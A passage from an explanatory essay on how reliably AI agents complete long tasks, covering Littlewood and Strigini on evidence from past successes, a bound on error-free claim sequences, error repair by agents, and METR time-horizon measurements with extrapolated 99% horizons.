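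Success on earlier tasks is also limited evidence of success on a new one. According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who began with no information should expect a method that has succeeded in all n trials to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 67% after one success, and it takes 18 successes to reach 95%. The formula assumes that the new task is similar to the old ones, and they point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure similarity between software products. The same is true of agent tasks, where adding one checker to each side reduced GPT-5.2's success rate from 100% to zero.

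Littlewood and Strigini (2011) distinguish a low failure rate from the possibility that a program has no faults. Good engineering practice and proofs are mainly evidence that it has none. The distinction matters for claims about unlimited length because, if c is any fixed number above zero, the chance of an error-free run approaches zero as the task gets longer. But if a developer has good grounds for being 90% sure that c is exactly zero, the chance of an error-free run stays near 90% at any length, provided that the margin also holds and the system adds votes as needed.

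An explanation of why no step can be hard may therefore be stronger evidence for such a claim than another million error-free steps. It could rest on exhaustive tests of every type of step, or on a program that handles the operations the model gets wrong. It also has to cover steps that nobody has tried. Littlewood and Strigini warn that when testing is short compared with the reliability claimed, almost all the confidence in the claim comes from what the observer believed beforehand.

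They say the limit on what engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence, and that it can change as knowledge improves. They deny having set a universal numerical limit.

### Correct results from runs with errors

Most tasks need a correct result, not an error-free run. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…*, separates the two mathematically. The paper treats a model's output as a series of claims, such as the intermediate totals in a calculation, and assumes that someone can judge whether each claim is correct. Suppose that after any series of correct claims, the next one has at least a probability α of being wrong. The first claim is then correct with probability at most 1 − α, the first two with probability at most (1 − α)², and the first M with probability at most

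(1 − α)^M

The proof doesn't require errors to be independent, because α applies after every correct history. Pakniyat leaves measuring α for particular models to future work.

This bound does not rule out long error-free runs for a system that votes. If there are no hard steps, requiring a larger lead in the vote can make α as small as needed. If each step has an independent chance c of being hard, α cannot fall below c/2, and with many votes it approaches c, so the bound becomes the hard-step limit.

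Pakniyat also stresses that the bound applies to the history, not to the final claim, because a later claim can correct an earlier mistake. In the Towers of Hanoi, too, a player who makes a wrong but legal move can still finish the puzzle from the resulting position in at most 1,048,575 further moves, though not necessarily by MAKER's strategy. Von Neumann's circuits give the right answer with high probability even though some gates misfire in almost every run.

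An agent that repairs its errors can complete much longer tasks. If it errs on 1% of steps and never repairs its errors, it has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. If it repairs 99% of them, one step in 10,000 introduces a lasting error, and the agent has an even chance of completing a task of about 6,900 steps. The limit on task length has the same form as the one for hard steps, but c is now the share of steps with errors that the agent never repairs. Such errors include a misunderstanding that no later test reveals and an action that nobody can reverse, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

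Going back may not help at a hard step, because the agent will probably make the same mistake again.

### Measured task lengths

METR measures whether an agent's results are correct, so an agent can make mistakes and still succeed if it repairs them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given probability, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80%.

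Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

These figures do not show how long a task can be if success has to be nearly certain. The table extrapolates from a 27-hour horizon using the two curves that Ord fitted to METR's earlier data, one with a constant hazard rate and the other a Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

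| Required chance of success | Constant hazard | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds |

The constant-hazard and Weibull curves give the same horizon at 50% by construction. Their horizons differ by a factor of 2 at 80%, 17 at 99% and 78 at 99.9%. Neither calculation is a measurement of a current model at these levels. If the 50% horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months and the curve kept its shape, the 99% horizon would reach 27 hours in about 22 months with a constant hazard and in about three years with the Weibull curve.

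METR (2026) explains why its data cannot settle the matter. Its usual method fits a curve with only two parameters, so results on difficult tasks affect the estimate for easy ones. If a model improves on tasks it seldom solves, its estimated 80% horizon can fall. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when mistakes are serious and hard to detect.

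METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. That is about how many successes without a failure it takes to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be allowed to have faulty tests or descriptions. If 2% were impossible to pass, even a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.
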